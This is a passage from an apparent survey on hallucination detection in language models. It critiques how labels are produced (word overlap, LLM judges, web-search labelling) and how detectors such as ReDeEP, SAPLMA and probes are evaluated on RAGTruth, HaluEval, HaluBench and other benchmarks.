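Some new work still uses word overlap. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, count an answer as correct if its average ROUGE-L over the references is at least 0.7, or if BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, exceeds 0.5 for any reference. If the reference is one word, a single extra word in the answer puts ROUGE-L below 0.7. Averaging also lowers scores unfairly when a question has several valid answers, since a perfect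 match to one of three unrelated references scores only 0.33. The BLEURT test may still accept some of these answers. Sharma and colleagues report over 99% agreement with another set of labels, but those come from nearly the same rule, so the agreement is no evidence that the labels are factually correct. They acknowledge that their labels inherit the biases of the metrics.

Other 2026 papers combine word overlap with LLM judges or have switched to LLM judges. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses word overlap for one dataset and DeepSeek-V3 as a judge for three others, accepting a match to any of several references. *DRIFT* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge. The benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses ROUGE only to filter examples, and the AUROCs of the detectors tested on it differed by at most 0.05 between ranges of the ROUGE score.

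Using ROUGE to grade very short answers is defensible. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, compare it to marking a short-answer exam by keywords, and point out that a few added words can cause errors in methods based on text embeddings. The rescoring study partly supports them. With example answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% under ROUGE-L and 29.2% under the judge. For Mistral, the gap between the two scores narrowed only from 31 percentage points to 15, so researchers should check that a model's answers are brief.

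Mittal and Mittal (2026) show in *Does the Ranking Hold?* how an implausible accuracy can reveal bad labels. They used word overlap with the multiple-choice options to grade two 3-billion-parameter models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The labels implied accuracies of about 60%, whereas published results for models of this size are below 30%. All four detectors had AUROCs near chance, between 0.46 and 0.59.

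The paper treats its other labels, from exact match and word overlap on TriviaQA, as reliable because the same detectors reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 against them. But those labels imply that Llama 3.2 3B answered only 6.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 3B only 2.5%, whereas Liu, Jain and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen 2.5 3B gets at least 43% of TriviaQA right. Compressing the model to 4 bits is unlikely to explain the gap, so the grading probably rejected many correct answers. The AUROCs also depend on only 12 answers labelled correct for Llama and 5 for Qwen, too few to support the paper's conclusion that the ranking of detectors reverses between the two models.

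### Where model judges fail

A judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the choice of model or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that using a single judge can give a detector's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many differences between detectors. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halves that deviation, and using more than ten judges reduces it little further.

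If the same model judges the answers and supplies the detector's score, its mistakes will appear in both, and Santilli and colleagues warn that this may inflate the detector's measured performance. *DRIFT* describes how a judge may also give a model credit for mentioning the right answer in its reasoning, even though its final answer is wrong.

A judge that compares answers with a reference also does badly on tasks with many valid outputs. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on a task that involved writing text to meet fixed constraints, where a valid output could have a completely different meaning from the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced detector rankings that correlated with those from exact checks.

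Human labels have limits too. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, so a faulty reference produces a wrong label even when the judge and all the raters agree. Gemma's answer "species richness", described earlier, would probably fail this test because the reference was "biodiversity".

### Rules for labels

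The labels should be independent of the detector. The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the answers and from any model the detector uses. Evaluators should also report the AUROC of answer length under the same labels, which would expose the most common bias that labels and detectors share.

Refusals should be labelled separately from wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama declined 924 of 4,150 questions from the SQuAD dataset when the prompt included examples. These refusals were labelled wrong and make up about 27% of all answers with that label, so a detector could get much of its score by flagging refusals, which no user would mistake for factual claims.

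Each question should come with a list of every acceptable answer, and the label for a model's answer should depend on the listed answer it matches best. When judges disagree about an answer, someone should read the question and its reference, because the reference may be ambiguous or out of date.

People should check a random sample of all the answers, because a sample chosen for disagreements can't give the overall error rate of the labels. With 200 answers and 90% agreement, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is roughly 85% to 93%. Evaluators should report kappa as well as raw agreement, because if 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a grader that marks everything wrong agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. They can also report short and long answers separately to show whether the grader's mistakes depend on length.

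## Reliance on a supplied document versus stored knowledge

A model that answers from a supplied document can take a statement from the document or from what it learned in training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) proposed a detector of the same name that measures the use of both sources inside the model. They expected unfaithful responses to show too little copying from the document and too much use of stored knowledge. ReDeEP therefore directly classifies which source the model relied on, but it is meant to detect whether a response is faithful to the document, not whether it is factually correct.

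### How the two scores work

The first score measures copying. The attention step in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and LLaMA-2 7B has 1,024 of them. For each chosen head and each token of the response, ReDeEP does the following:

1. It finds the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most attention.
2. It averages the last-layer hidden states of those tokens into one vector, e.
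3. It computes the cosine similarity between e and x, the last-layer hidden state of the response token: E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

E is high when the token resembles the part of the document that the head attends to.

The second score measures how much stored knowledge a feed-forward step adds. ReDeEP takes the hidden states just before and just after the step and converts each into probabilities for the next token, as if it came from the last layer. The score P is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the measure Cheang and colleagues used to sort errors.

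The score of a token combines the two:

score = α · ΣP − β · ΣE

The first sum runs over chosen layers and the second over chosen heads. Both weights are positive, so stored knowledge raises the score and copying lowers it. The response's score is the average over its tokens. A second version works on chunks of text and uses a separate embedding model to compare each chunk of the response with the part of the document that gets the most attention. Half of that version therefore compares texts and provides little information about the model's internal state.

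In LLaMA-2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average copying score on faithful responses, and late feed-forward steps added more on unfaithful ones. Sun and colleagues also randomised the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, amplified five feed-forward steps tenfold. Each change lowered the probability of faithful responses more than the same change to neighbouring parts did. These results show that the parts matter for writing a faithful response, but not that the scores can pick out an unfaithful one.

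### True but unfaithful

Sun and colleagues assume that the document is accurate. If it is wrong, like the earlier text that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, ReDeEP would probably flag a model that answers "Paris" from stored knowledge, because the model copied little from the document and added a lot. It would probably pass a model that copies "Mars". Both verdicts would be factually wrong, even though ReDeEP would have correctly identified whether the model relied on the document or on stored knowledge.

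The main test data also measure whether the source supports a response, not whether the response is true. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six models to prompts that include source material. Two annotators marked every passage that the source did not support. These passages count as hallucinations even if they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data don't mention payment. Of the 14,289 marked passages, 1,928 (13%) carry a note that they may be true. In question answering, the share is 29%.

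Copying doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Both details come from the source, but the response combines them incorrectly, and even a perfect measure of copying would probably miss the error.

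RAGTruth doesn't label whether each statement came from the supplied document or the model's stored knowledge. It can be used to test whether ReDeEP's two scores predict faithfulness, but not whether ReDeEP correctly identifies which source the model relied on.

### A rule that uses only the task

RAGTruth has three tasks: answering everyday questions from three passages, summarising news, and writing an overview of a restaurant or bar from structured data (data-to-text). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at the tasks separately in a Samsung study, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. LLaMA-2 7B's responses were unfaithful 86% of the time in data-to-text, 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries.

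A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else, without using the response's content, had an AUROC of 0.712 on the test set. The token version of ReDeEP scored 0.733 and the chunk version 0.746. Two trained probes that Sun and colleagues had used for comparison scored 0.714 and 0.704.

When each task was scored separately, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. The data-to-text figure is below chance, but it is based on only 27 faithful responses, and a rough 95% interval (0.28 to 0.51) just includes 0.5.

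The rule's score follows from the mix of tasks. The test set has 150 responses per task, and the reported precision figures imply that 123 were unfaithful in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 unfaithful responses (54%) and flags 27 of 224 faithful ones (12%). The formula used earlier for a feature that is either active or inactive applies to the rule too:

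AUROC = (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.712

If all three tasks had the same share of unfaithful responses, the two rates would be equal and the rule would score 0.5. With two equally large tasks, where 95% of responses are unfaithful in one and 5% in the other, a rule like this would score 0.95.

The test set gives 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs of an unfaithful and a faithful response, and both responses come from the same task in only about a quarter of them. The per-task figures are enough to calculate how well ReDeEP did on same-task pairs and on pairs from different tasks.

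| Pairs | Number | Task rule | ReDeEP (token version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the same task | 13,466 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Responses from different tasks | 37,158 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All pairs | 50,624 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

ReDeEP beats chance almost entirely on pairs that the task rule ranks about as well as it does. Someone deciding which of two restaurant overviews to check gets much less help from ReDeEP than they would expect from its score of 0.73.

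The same thing happened with LLaMA-2 13B, where the gaps between tasks were larger. Its responses were unfaithful 95% of the time in data-to-text and 31% to 40% of the time in the other tasks. The rule's AUROC rose to 0.81 and ReDeEP's to 0.82, but ReDeEP scored between 0.53 and 0.67 within individual tasks.

A linear probe on LLaMA-2 7B's last layer recognised data-to-text prompts, which contain JSON, with an AUROC of 1.0, so a trained detector can easily learn to use the task as a shortcut. ReDeEP's scores probably differ between tasks for another reason, since prose written from a list of fields resembles its source less than a news summary does.

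A developer whose product handles all three tasks might want the riskier task flagged more often, but doesn't need a detector for that, because the developer already knows which task each prompt belongs to. Niu and colleagues reported their results per task from the start, so the dataset is not at fault.

### Simpler classifiers

Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with classifiers trained on LLaMA-2 7B's internal states. One was SAPLMA, a small network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced to classify statements as true or false. Another used sparse autoencoder features instead of raw hidden states.

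| AUROC, LLaMA-2 7B | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP (token version) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The plain linear probe beat ReDeEP on every task, and the autoencoder features gave no consistent improvement over the linear probe. The ranking changes with the model, however. On LLaMA-3 8B, the linear probe reached 0.88 on questions but performed at chance on the other two tasks. The table reports each probe's best layer, which slightly overstates the probes' performance.

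The autoencoder classifier, by contrast, is at a disadvantage. Its AUROCs exactly match those calculated from its yes-or-no verdicts. On questions, for example, it flagged 41 of 52 unfaithful responses and 36 of 98 faithful ones, which gives 0.71 by the formula above. An AUROC calculated from verdicts is usually lower than one calculated from scores, because it ignores how the scores rank responses on the same side of the threshold. Most of the linear probe's and random forest's figures seem to have the same problem.

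### Transfer to other tasks and datasets

A classifier that has learned what unfaithful responses have in common should also work on a task it has not seen. Dubanowska and colleagues trained classifiers on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. On LLaMA-2 7B, the linear probe's AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56 and the random forest's between 0.49 and 0.54. The linear probe had learned little that could transfer, since its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on.

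They also used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. LLaMA-3 70B judged the models' answers against reference answers. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD for LLaMA-2 7B, and classifiers trained on SQuAD scored 0.45 to 0.50 on RAGTruth as a whole. A linear probe trained and tested on SQuAD reached 0.69.

ReDeEP has no trained probe, but its settings also transfer badly. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3 8B with Dolly, a second collection of document-based tasks.

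| Tested on | Settings tuned on RAGTruth | Settings tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Dolly | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Sun and colleagues use very different settings for this model on the two datasets, with three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward steps on RAGTruth but only one head and one step on Dolly. It is hard to see 30 of 32 steps as a small set of late layers that hold the stored knowledge. The Dolly settings may work on RAGTruth only because the differences between RAGTruth's tasks remain.

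The detectors Dubanowska and colleagues tested transferred poorly, but their conclusion that every method does no better than random outside its training data is slightly too strong. On LLaMA-3 8B, a random forest trained on data-to-text reached an AUROC of 0.63 on questions. The autoencoder classifier flagged every response in most of its transfer tests, which gives exactly 0.50 under their way of computing AUROC, however well the underlying scores rank the responses. SAPLMA's figures do reflect its ranking, and they ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 between tasks. In 2026, *PARALLAX* reported scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for 22 detection methods on RAGTruth.

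Probes on a separate model that only reads the finished response have done better. *Grounding Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 for these probes, but lists as a limitation that pooled evaluation inflates all its headline numbers. Like the second model in Tan and colleagues' test, the reading model has no access to the processing mode of the model that wrote the response, so the probes presumably detect whether the response fits the document.

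Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- start from a precise definition of hallucination
- compare a detector with simple rules based on features of the training data, and with linear probes
- tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it needs no training
- check that its verdicts obey logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts
- try to mark the part of the response that is wrong

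The cross-dataset test is the most useful of these, but it is fair only if both datasets define an error the same way. RAGTruth marks any unsupported detail in a long response, while the SQuAD labels record whether a short answer matches a reference. These tests also suggest narrower targets, such as how a model switches between the document and stored knowledge. ReDeEP's two scores are an attempt to measure this, but they still need to be tested on responses labeled by whether the model used the document or stored knowledge.

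### Negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30B. After training on true and false statements about several other topics, the probe classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%.

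Accuracy below 50% means that the probe often gave a sentence and its negation the same verdict. A probe that detects whether the words of a sentence belong together would do this, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "doesn't". Such a probe would be closer to detecting a stored association than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the original data just as well, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed".

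Later work has partly solved the problem. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that training on both affirmative and negated statements yields a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false for both. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes only on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, the bar for success was very low, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

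Poor transfer also doesn't prove that a general signal is missing. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements, including empirical, logical and fictional ones. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. Dubanowska and colleagues used small models and trained each transfer classifier on one task or one dataset, so a probe trained on many kinds of unfaithful response might still transfer.

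## Test questions that give the answer away

Many of the probes described so far were trained on sentences that researchers wrote. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) describe the data used for SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe. A program filled templates with facts, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", and made false versions by swapping in a random value, such as 34. A detector in a real product has to find false statements that the model itself generated, and no decent model would generate the statement that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34.

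The hidden state at a token depends on that token and everything before it. A model usually gives each token of its own answer a fairly high probability before writing it, and running the finished answer through the model again after the same prompt reproduces the same hidden states. If researchers substitute somebody else's text, the model may have given the next word a probability near zero, and the hidden states from there on can reflect that mismatch. A probe can learn to detect the mismatch. It will do well on the hydrogen example, but it has little to detect when DeepSeek-V3 gives a wrong birthday for Kalai, because the model itself predicted the wrong text. Researchers therefore need answers that the model produced to see its internal state when it made the error.

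### More realistic statements

Servedio and colleagues rebuilt SAPLMA and tested it on progressively more realistic statements. To make the false statements plausible, they filled each template with every wrong value in the dataset and measured each sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. They kept a fact only if the true sentence was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. They then picked a false version with perplexity at most 10% higher than that of the true sentence.

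They also collected statements from the model itself. The model answered each TriviaQA question ten times, GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and the researchers kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. The table shows the probe's accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with random false values | Same kind, other topics | 83% |
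| Templates with plausible false values | Templates with random false values | 74% |
| Templates with plausible false values | Same kind, other topics | 77% |
| The model's own TriviaQA answers | Same kind, other quiz sites | 59% |

The probe scored only a few points lower on plausible falsehoods, but it did little better than guessing on the model's own answers. Results for an older model, OPT-6.7B, were no better, at 56% to 58%.

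The 59% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Recognising hard questions helps a probe a lot on a normal mix, but it can't help here because every question in the set has both correct and wrong answers. The selection also removes errors that the model makes every time. The dataset stores each answer without its question, so the model apparently processed the answer alone, and the probe would then not have read the states that produced the answer. *Inside-Out*, which kept the question, found a useful signal among several answers to the same question.

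### A test that text similarity can pass

*PARALLAX*, from May 2026, compares 22 detection methods on six datasets. It runs all the methods on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of the methods on eleven other open-weight models. It calls four of the datasets "teacher-forced", meaning the prompt contains the answer text, and the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, "live-generated", meaning the model writes freely.

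*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest example of a teacher-forced dataset that gives the answer away, because a detector can do well on it by recognizing ChatGPT's phrasing. The right answers are mostly short phrases from an existing dataset. ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. It was given the question, a supporting passage and the right answer, and told to write a plausible wrong answer, which could be about five words longer than the right one. One false answer reads "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York", where the name of a city would have been enough.

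*PARALLAX* reports that a text-similarity score computed without access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The paper's new probe, which uses changes in hidden states between four upper layers, reached 0.96. When the researchers had the model write its own answers to the same questions, the probe's AUROC dropped to 0.62. This drop is the study's best evidence that supplied answers inflate scores.

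| AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | not given | 0.77 |
| Layer-change probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| MIND (no human labels) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope (no human labels) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
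| Probe on the variance of hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

*PARALLAX* concludes that only the two supervised probes, SAPLMA and the layer-change probe, work consistently. It also concludes that methods without labels perform near chance and that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Its results don't quite support these conclusions. On RAGTruth, the variance probe scored 0.78, far too high to be luck, and another method scored 0.39. On HaluBench, MIND and HaloScope did better than chance, though worse than text similarity.

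### Problems with the controls

An AUROC above 0.85 has to pass the three checks described earlier: a bootstrap interval, a comparison with shuffled labels and a comparison with the text baseline. Only three results, all on HaluBench, pass all three checks. The checks are appropriate, but there is a problem with how *PARALLAX* carries out each one.

The text baseline has the formula

score = cos(v(false answer), v(reference answer))

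where v turns a text into a list of word weights, with rare words counting more. This gives one number for a pair of answers, but an AUROC needs a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair get the same number, the AUROC is 0.5. If the researchers instead compare each answer with the reference, the right answer is compared with itself and gets the maximum score, so the AUROC is about 1 on any dataset. Neither reading produces the reported 0.71 on MedHallu. The researchers must have used some other rule, and the formula doesn't reveal it. Any version that needs the reference answer also has information that no detector has in use.

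A better text baseline is a simple classifier, trained on the same examples as the probe, that scores one answer at a time from the words of the question and answer. HaluEval would probably still look easy with this baseline.

For the shuffling check, the researchers keep the trained probe and shuffle the labels of the test answers. Any fixed set of scores has an average AUROC of 0.5 on shuffled labels, so every detector passes, even one that has memorised the test set. Training the probe on shuffled labels, as in Brzezinka's test of the Bielik models, is more informative.

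The bootstrap interval for the layer-change probe on HaluBench runs from 0.889 to 0.938. *PARALLAX* reports holding out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would be 100 answers here, but that few would give an interval about twice as wide. The width fits a test on all 500 answers, so the score probably comes from cross-validation. That is fine if the probe that scored each answer had not trained on it. Otherwise, the score is too optimistic.

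The study also reports three different AUROCs for the layer-change probe on MedHallu: 0.55 in the main results, 0.89 in the check of high scores and 0.40 in a test of transfer between datasets. Its figures are therefore best treated as rough.

### Who wrote the answers

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built HaluBench from about 15,000 existing or altered answers, not from answers written by the models under test. About 10,000 come from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth, and the other 4,000 from four question-answering datasets. Half of those 4,000 are the original correct answers, and the other half are correct answers that GPT-4o changed slightly to contradict the document. If *PARALLAX* drew its 500 answers from HaluBench in proportion, two thirds of them come from HaluEval, the dataset it tells readers to discount.

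The results fit this description better than "live-generated". One method that *PARALLAX* describes as needing the answer in the prompt had the highest score on HaluBench, 0.97. The layer-change probe did almost as well on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model (0.90) as on Llama 3.3 70B, as one might expect if both models processed the same supplied answers. A figure in the paper shows text similarity scoring about 0.50 on live-generated data, but the results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and has no score for RAGTruth. On HaluBench, text similarity alone achieves about two thirds of the best probes' advantage over chance.

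Ravi and colleagues say that most of HaluBench's labels follow from how they made the answers, with original answers labeled supported and altered ones unsupported. Human annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of 200. *PARALLAX* says instead that the labels come from a model acting as a judge, which would be a weakness because GPT-4o's verdicts matched the benchmark's labels only 86.5% of the time. The labels record faithfulness to the document, not factual correctness, so the 0.91 is fairly good evidence that a probe can tell when a supplied answer doesn't fit a document, but weak evidence that it can detect a model's own factual errors.

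RAGTruth's answers are real model outputs, which Niu and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, but none of these models is among the twelve in *PARALLAX*. The human labels apply only to those answers, so *PARALLAX* must have run Llama 3.3 on text that other models had written. Its near-chance result therefore doesn't show whether a probe can detect Llama 3.3's own unfaithful answers.

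### Why other studies score higher on RAGTruth

Authorship can't be the whole reason for the low scores, because *Grounding Probes* also reads other models' answers and reaches 0.88 to 0.89. The amount of training data is a more likely reason. *Grounding Probes* trains on 15,090 answers, while *PARALLAX* trains on about 400, and its layer-change probe has 49,164 inputs. A linear probe with that many inputs can usually fit 400 labels perfectly without learning anything that applies to new answers. Even with 15,090 answers, the probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.09 to 0.20 higher in AUROC on training answers than on new ones. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers.

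The mix of data also affects detectors' scores. *PARALLAX* describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it seems to leave out the restaurant overviews, whose high error rate helps detectors on pooled data. *Grounding Probes* pools all three tasks and all six models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each unfaithful in about 14% of their responses, and Mistral 7B in 66%. Ranking each response by its model's error rate on that task, without using the text, would give an AUROC of 0.84 on the full dataset, based on the counts that Niu and colleagues give for each model and task.

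The probe isn't given the name of the model that wrote a response, but it may detect the style of a weak model. Style can't be its only signal, because leaving one model's responses out of training lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. Within single tasks, the probes scored 0.86 to 0.88 on restaurant overviews, 0.86 to 0.87 on questions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries, but each task still mixes responses from the six models, so style may contribute to these scores too.

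LettuceDetect, a classifier that uses only the text of the document, question and response, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on the same test. This score doesn't mean the test gives the answer away, because the task is to compare a response with its document. The probes alone scored only 0.015 to 0.030 higher, but averaging the best probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the two seem to make partly different mistakes. Response length alone reached 0.71 on the question-answering task, which is more concerning because length has no bearing on whether the document supports a response.

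### Answers from the model under test

In *OpenHalDet* (June 2026), Li and colleagues have each model write its own answers, even on datasets that come with ready-made answers. For each question, they save the main answer, five sampled answers, the token probabilities and the hidden states, and every detector works from the same record. GPT-4o mini then compares the main answer with the reference and labels it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention.

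| RAGTruth | *PARALLAX* | *Grounding Probes* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Other models | Other models | The model under test |
| Who labelled them | People | People | GPT-4o mini |
| Answers for training | About 400 | 15,090 | 60% of the model's answers |
| AUROC of supervised probes | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 0.78 (SAPLMA) |

SAPLMA's result covers four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It is the most relevant of the three for monitoring a model's own output, although the labels are less reliable than human ones. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.74 on the same answers, and reading the hidden states improved on that by 0.03 to 0.08.

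These results also contradict the claim that methods without labels perform near chance. MIND scored 0.63 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.51 in *PARALLAX*, which used its own version of MIND. But HaloScope stayed close to chance, at 0.57 to 0.61.

Scores vary a lot between tasks. SAPLMA reached 0.86 to 0.93 on tool use, 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, and only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries. On average, detectors that read internal states barely beat those that use only probabilities, and on the smallest model they did slightly worse (0.659 versus 0.665).

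Readers should be cautious about the exact figures. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results table is below 0.50, so the researchers probably reversed the scores that pointed the wrong way, as in *The Illusion of Progress*. Reversing them makes useless detectors look slightly useful.

*OpenHalDet* also has no text-only control. Because the model writes its own answers, the text no longer conflicts with the model's predictions, but a probe can still do well by recognising hard questions or, in tool use, badly formed commands. The saved answers would make it easy to train one classifier on the question alone and another on the question and answer. SAPLMA's 0.93 on tool use would mean much less if either classifier scored nearly as high.

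## Detecting made-up details in long answers

A long biography may contain a few made-up details among many true ones, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show readers which details to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to mark false details while a model is still writing. The probes score entities, meaning names, dates, places, quantities and citations. An entity occupies specific tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of its sentence.

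### Labels from web search

Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts on specialist topics, notable people, research literature and landmark court cases. Every prompt asks for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to make something up.

Claude 4 Sonnet then read each answer, picked out the entities and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. A true detail that Claude could not confirm counts as a hallucination. So does a real name in the wrong context, because the labels are meant to record factual correctness, not just whether the entity exists.

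Claude occasionally labelled text that was not in the answer, such as a claim about an investment in Facebook. The researchers discarded every label whose text did not appear word for word in the answer.

### Scoring an entity by its worst token

The linear probe has the form described earlier and gives each token i a probability p_i of belonging to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens:

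score = max p_i

The maximum makes sense because the error often sits in one token. In "born in 2002", only the "02" may be wrong. The training loss combines two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) · (penalty summed over tokens) + ω · (penalty summed over entities, using the highest p_i in each)

The penalty grows as the probability moves away from the label. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first fits every token and later needs only one high-scoring token in each false entity.

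A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. These weights change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, while the linear probe leaves the hidden states unchanged. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions with long answers, MATH contains mathematics problems, and neither was in the training data.

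| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a false alarm rate of 10% on LongFact, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the false entities, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

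Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage here because the researchers cut the answer off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. After "She was born", one continuation might give a year and another a town, and semantic entropy would count that as disagreement even if both were true.

The TriviaQA score is also inflated, but for a different reason. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions on which five sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, so a probe can do well by telling easy questions from hard ones.

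The LoRA weights also affect what the model writes. With the settings behind the main results for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's replies to the original's in only 34% of comparisons, and accuracy on the MMLU benchmark fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised these figures to 53% and 71.2%, and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890. That version is the better choice for using a LoRA probe on a model's live output.

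### How label errors affect the scores

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two main ways. A person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them (95% interval roughly 71% to 92%). In a larger check, a language model planted 904 errors in 100 passages of rephrased Wikipedia text. Claude caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unchanged text.

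Suppose these rates hold for real answers, and 200 of 1,000 entities are false. Claude would flag 161 of the false entities and 126 of the 800 correct ones, so only 56% of the 287 flagged entities would be false.

The labels on the other side are much cleaner. Whenever Claude labelled a passage that contained a planted error, it labelled it false, so the errors it missed were ones it never labelled at all. These drop out of the test instead of counting as sound. If Claude's mistakes were unrelated to the probe's scores, Santilli and colleagues' formula for mislabelled answers would give

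measured AUROC = 0.5 + 0.56 × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Under these assumptions, a perfect detector would score 0.78, but the LoRA probe scored 0.90, so at least one of them is wrong. Claude may make fewer mistakes on real answers than on the planted passages, which averaged nine errors each. With 200 false entities in 1,000, a perfect detector could reach 0.90 only if Claude wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the correct ones.

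The probe may instead predict Claude's labelling mistakes. An obscure but true detail is hard to confirm by web search and is also likely to be unfamiliar to the model the probe reads. Claude and the probe would then both flag it, and the 0.90 AUROC would overstate how well the probe detects falsehoods. Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by about 0.01, but a second Claude model with the same kind of search probably makes many of the same mistakes. A few thousand careful human labels would help settle the question.

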